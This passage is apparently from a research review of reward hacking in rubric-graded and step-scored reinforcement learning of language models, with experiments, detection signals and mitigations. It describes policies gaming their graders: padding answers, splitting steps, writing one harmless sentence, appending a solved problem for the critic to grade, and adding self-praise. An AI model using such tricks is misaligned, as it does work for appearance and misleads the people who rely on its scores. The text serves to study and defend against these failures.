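The researchers compared the judges' verdicts every 25 training steps on 300 test questions per field. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous comparison. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

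exploitation rate = (weight newly credited and rejected by the whole panel) / (weight newly credited)

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

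Late in the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member considered met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with the share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

The rise is better evidence of hacking than the level, because a judge also makes mistakes on answers that nobody has optimized. The untrained model earned about 24.6% of the medical rubric weight from the panel. Combined with GPT-4o-mini's error rates, this gives a rough estimate of how many of its credits were already wrong before training:

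0.103 / (0.246 + 0.103 − 0.068) = 0.37

The same calculation for gpt-oss-120B gives 18%. These figures are close to the observed rates, which started at 39% for the weak judge and stayed at 15–21% for the strong judge. The study concludes that a strong judge reduces hacking without eliminating it, but in medicine the strong judge's remaining errors may be mostly ordinary. In science, the observed rates were higher than the estimates (43% and 17%) from the start. One possible reason is that a wrong credit that comes and goes between comparisons counts as new each time it returns.

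The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers labelled by human experts, its members had F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, averaged over the "pass" and "fail" labels. gpt-oss-120B scored about 80 in both medicine and science, so by this measure it was about as accurate as the panel members, and some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

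Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall. Its score on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6% by step 450. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, so a developer watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

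### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's objections and wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds, which the examples below apply to the pens problem:

| Judge error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
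|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the full price and explains the discount | "The full price is 17." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that the discount is 1.70 | "Now take 10% off the 17." |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Applies the discount to the full price | "The pens are 10% off." |

Most errors of the first kind involved a criterion with two requirements, only one of which the answer met. These made up 32.9% of all cases, even though the grading prompt included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part. Splitting compound criteria would probably help more than repeating that instruction, but it wouldn't prevent the other two kinds of error.

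GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly identical for both and hardly changed during training. The study takes this as a sign that the errors reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics. The similarity may also come from the method, since both judges used the same rubrics and grading prompt, and GPT-5.4 explained the errors of both. GPT-5.4's prompt also presented the training judge as wrong, so GPT-5.4 could not report cases where the panel was wrong instead.

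### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To look for the second cause, the researchers had the three panel models compare the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel models did this twice, first with the rubric and then without it. Without the rubric, the panel models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

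Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 questions. On these, the majority of the three judge models preferred the trained model's answer 373 times (86%) with the rubric and the untrained model's answer 355 times (82%) without it. The study's text gives slightly lower figures, 85.8% and 78.4%. Each judge separately preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
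|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for "include" criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for "avoid" criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

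Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so this imbalance is hard to avoid. Marking schemes for proofs have a similar weakness when they give points for stating a lemma that the proof never uses.

However, judges without a rubric have biases too, and here their instructions favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities, and the judges also had to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower.

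The trained model's answers seem to fit that description. When answers to the same question met more "include" criteria, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). Extra false claims in medical advice are harmful, so the judges' preference is reasonable. But that preference depends on how much one values brevity, and the study has no human preferences to compare it with.

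The disagreement was smaller in a second comparison, which used HealthBench questions. With the rubric, the majority preferred the trained model on 68% of the questions without ties, and without it the majority preferred the untrained model on 57%. The study links the weaker effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to "avoid" criteria. That can't explain why judges who never saw those rubrics objected less, since they weren't used in training either. A simpler explanation is that the answers to these questions lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

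The evidence therefore suggests but does not establish that the rubrics caused the decline. A direct test would train the same policy with more weight on "avoid" criteria, but the study leaves this for later work.

### Both failures with step scores

Step scores can fail in the same two ways. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward.

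One of the two reward models, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and its estimate after the last step was used as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.246, the trained one 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

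(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

The other 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't make it better reasoning, since the reward model could also be overrating the wrong mathematics.

The second reward model, from Qwen, is trained to find wrong steps, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step in the solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy wrote only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the high score was arguably correct, but the reward didn't require any progress toward an answer. Taking the lowest score also discourages further work, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

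The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so its low accuracy is unsurprising. More importantly, the rewards rose to near their maximum anyway.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found exploits that depend on how a solution is divided. Their reward model writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict on the solution, much like a prompted critic. In one version, the reward for a solution with *k* correct steps out of *n* was

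0.4 × *k*/*n* + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is "correct", otherwise 0)

If the critic flags only the bad sum in the four-step pens solution, the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Splitting the first multiplication into seven trivial steps would make nine of ten steps correct and raise the reward to 0.36, even though the answer would still be wrong. The policy learned to split steps this way. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into one step. Xie and colleagues' policy did the same without comparisons between solutions.

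In a third, cruder exploit, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the critic graded that one instead. Rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

These loopholes were visible enough that Rahman and colleagues could close them with rules. They allowed only one answer per solution and no text after it, and rewarded only the critic's final verdict. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks then rose from 29.7% to 41.1%, compared with 38% for a policy trained on an answer check. Step critics can therefore provide useful rewards, but format rules won't stop a policy from exploiting the critic's mistakes about the mathematics.

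### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models regrade every answer during training is expensive, so the Scale AI researchers looked for a warning signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They call it the *self-internalization gap*.

First, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. Next, a program calculates how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric and without it. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token:

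Δ = (average log-probability without the rubric) − (average log-probability with it)

If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = −0.22. A value closer to zero means the policy is more likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric.

Those answers are a good target because the policy does far better when it can read the criteria. With the medical rubrics in its prompt, even the untrained model earned 75% of the available credit from the panel. Without them, the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38%. The gap should shrink if training teaches the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric, but it should stop shrinking or grow if the policy learns tricks that work only on the training judge.

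In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will usually correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, this happened in the middle of training, while the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end.

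Stopping at the right time made only a modest difference, though. In medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest gave up at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while stopping when the training judge's score peaked gave up 0.45 to 1.81 points. The 7-billion-parameter policy improved by about 13 points in total.

The signal also misses a rubric's omissions, because the answers it uses as a target were written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

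### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it difficult to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias instead. One judge graded whole responses with a rubric, and a second looked for one irrelevant feature. The reward was

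rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

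Hacking appeared in every run except two of the eight: blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think the policy rarely wrote these features there, so it had little chance to discover the bonus.

The timing of the other six seems to depend on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The *odds ratio* below is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. The last column gives an agent's estimate of when hacking began, based on its search of the training logs.

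| Planted feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

Features that correlated with good answers spread sooner, presumably because training rewarded them along with the rest of the answer. Once found, a feature usually spread quickly, but the format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. Even when asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

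The damage varied. On an instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. All three policies that hacked on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model, at 23.7 to 27.3. On HealthBench, only the self-praising policy fell below it. The others improved, though less than the policy trained without a bias. (A bonus worth half the maximum rubric score is probably larger than most natural biases.)

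The log-reading agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when the change began. It found the start of hacking in all six cases, with an average error of 20 training steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking emerged gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed three of the six.

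This suggests that hacking is easier to see in changes over time than in single answers. But all six runs contained hacking, so the comparison measures how well the agent dates the hacking, not how often it would raise a false alarm. Planted words and self-praise are also easier to notice than a habit of meeting only half of each compound criterion.

### Using a stronger judge

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120B cut the number of wrong credits to about a seventh and stopped the exploitation rate from rising. Quality also declined less in ratings made without a rubric. When GPT-5.4 was the rater, the overall score fell below the untrained model's by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

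Judge error and rubric omissions therefore both seem to contribute, and a better judge mainly helps with the first.

Cost is the usual reason for training with a weak judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. But a cheap judge isn't always weak. In the Scale AI comparison, the small open model gpt-oss-20B agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria, nearly as often as the 120-billion-parameter version.

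### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weak judge and changed the reward. At each training step, a program randomly leaves out some criteria and calculates the score from the rest. It scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric in one call anyway, so this adds no grading work.

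The aim is to make tricks that satisfy one criterion less reliable. Let *w<sub>k</sub>* be the weight of criterion *k*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* an answer's lead over the group's average on it. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, the answer's total lead has

mean = (1 − *f*) Σ *w<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub>*, variance = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*²*d<sub>k</sub>*²

Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead, one entirely on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. With *f* = 0.5, both average a lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Before GRPO rescales the scores, dropout therefore adds more noise to the reward for answers that depend on one criterion, without changing which answers training favours on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation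 of their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade whole responses to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, where over-credited criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected:

| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
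|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Sonnet score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average Sonnet score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Over-credited criteria, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it didn't prevent the decline. The science score still fell more than 12 points from its peak on average. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, if the developer could recognize that point.

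The medical gain could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so one run gained 3 points and the other gained nothing. The larger science gain at 8 billion parameters is more convincing, and the smaller models also improved in science.

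Dropping too much removes necessary information. In medicine, drop rates from 20% to 50% gave higher late scores than the ordinary run, while 60% gave a slightly lower one. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed also lowered the score, by 1.2 points, though a difference that small could again be chance.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If two criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. In their main comparisons, this raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, in medicine at 4 billion parameters, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, grouped dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, at 25.1% versus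 26.2%.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a team led by a different Yang, try to find missing criteria before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has language models attack a rubric and repair it:

1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
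2. A judge grades the response, and the attack continues only if it gets full marks.
3. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The first judge checks that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still intact.

This repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what it must include, and the repair adds those details.

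Yang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two whole responses a higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response, so concrete bad answers seem to be an important part of the method. The repairs mostly replaced or sharpened criteria, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

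They then trained three small policies on 2,000 questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on one chatbot benchmark was 33.6% with the repaired rubrics and 32.4% with the next best method.

These results show that the rubrics are better, but they don't directly show that the rubrics resist hacking. Yang and colleagues point out that their policies also led on every score adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the gains didn't come from padding. A stronger test would track both the training reward and an independent measure of quality throughout a long run, as the dropout experiments did.

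Attackers can also find only some of the possible defects. Even if the rubric checks that Paris is in Europe, a policy can still get the city's population wrong. A general criterion such as "makes no false claims" would cover both mistakes, but general wording leaves the judge more room for error.
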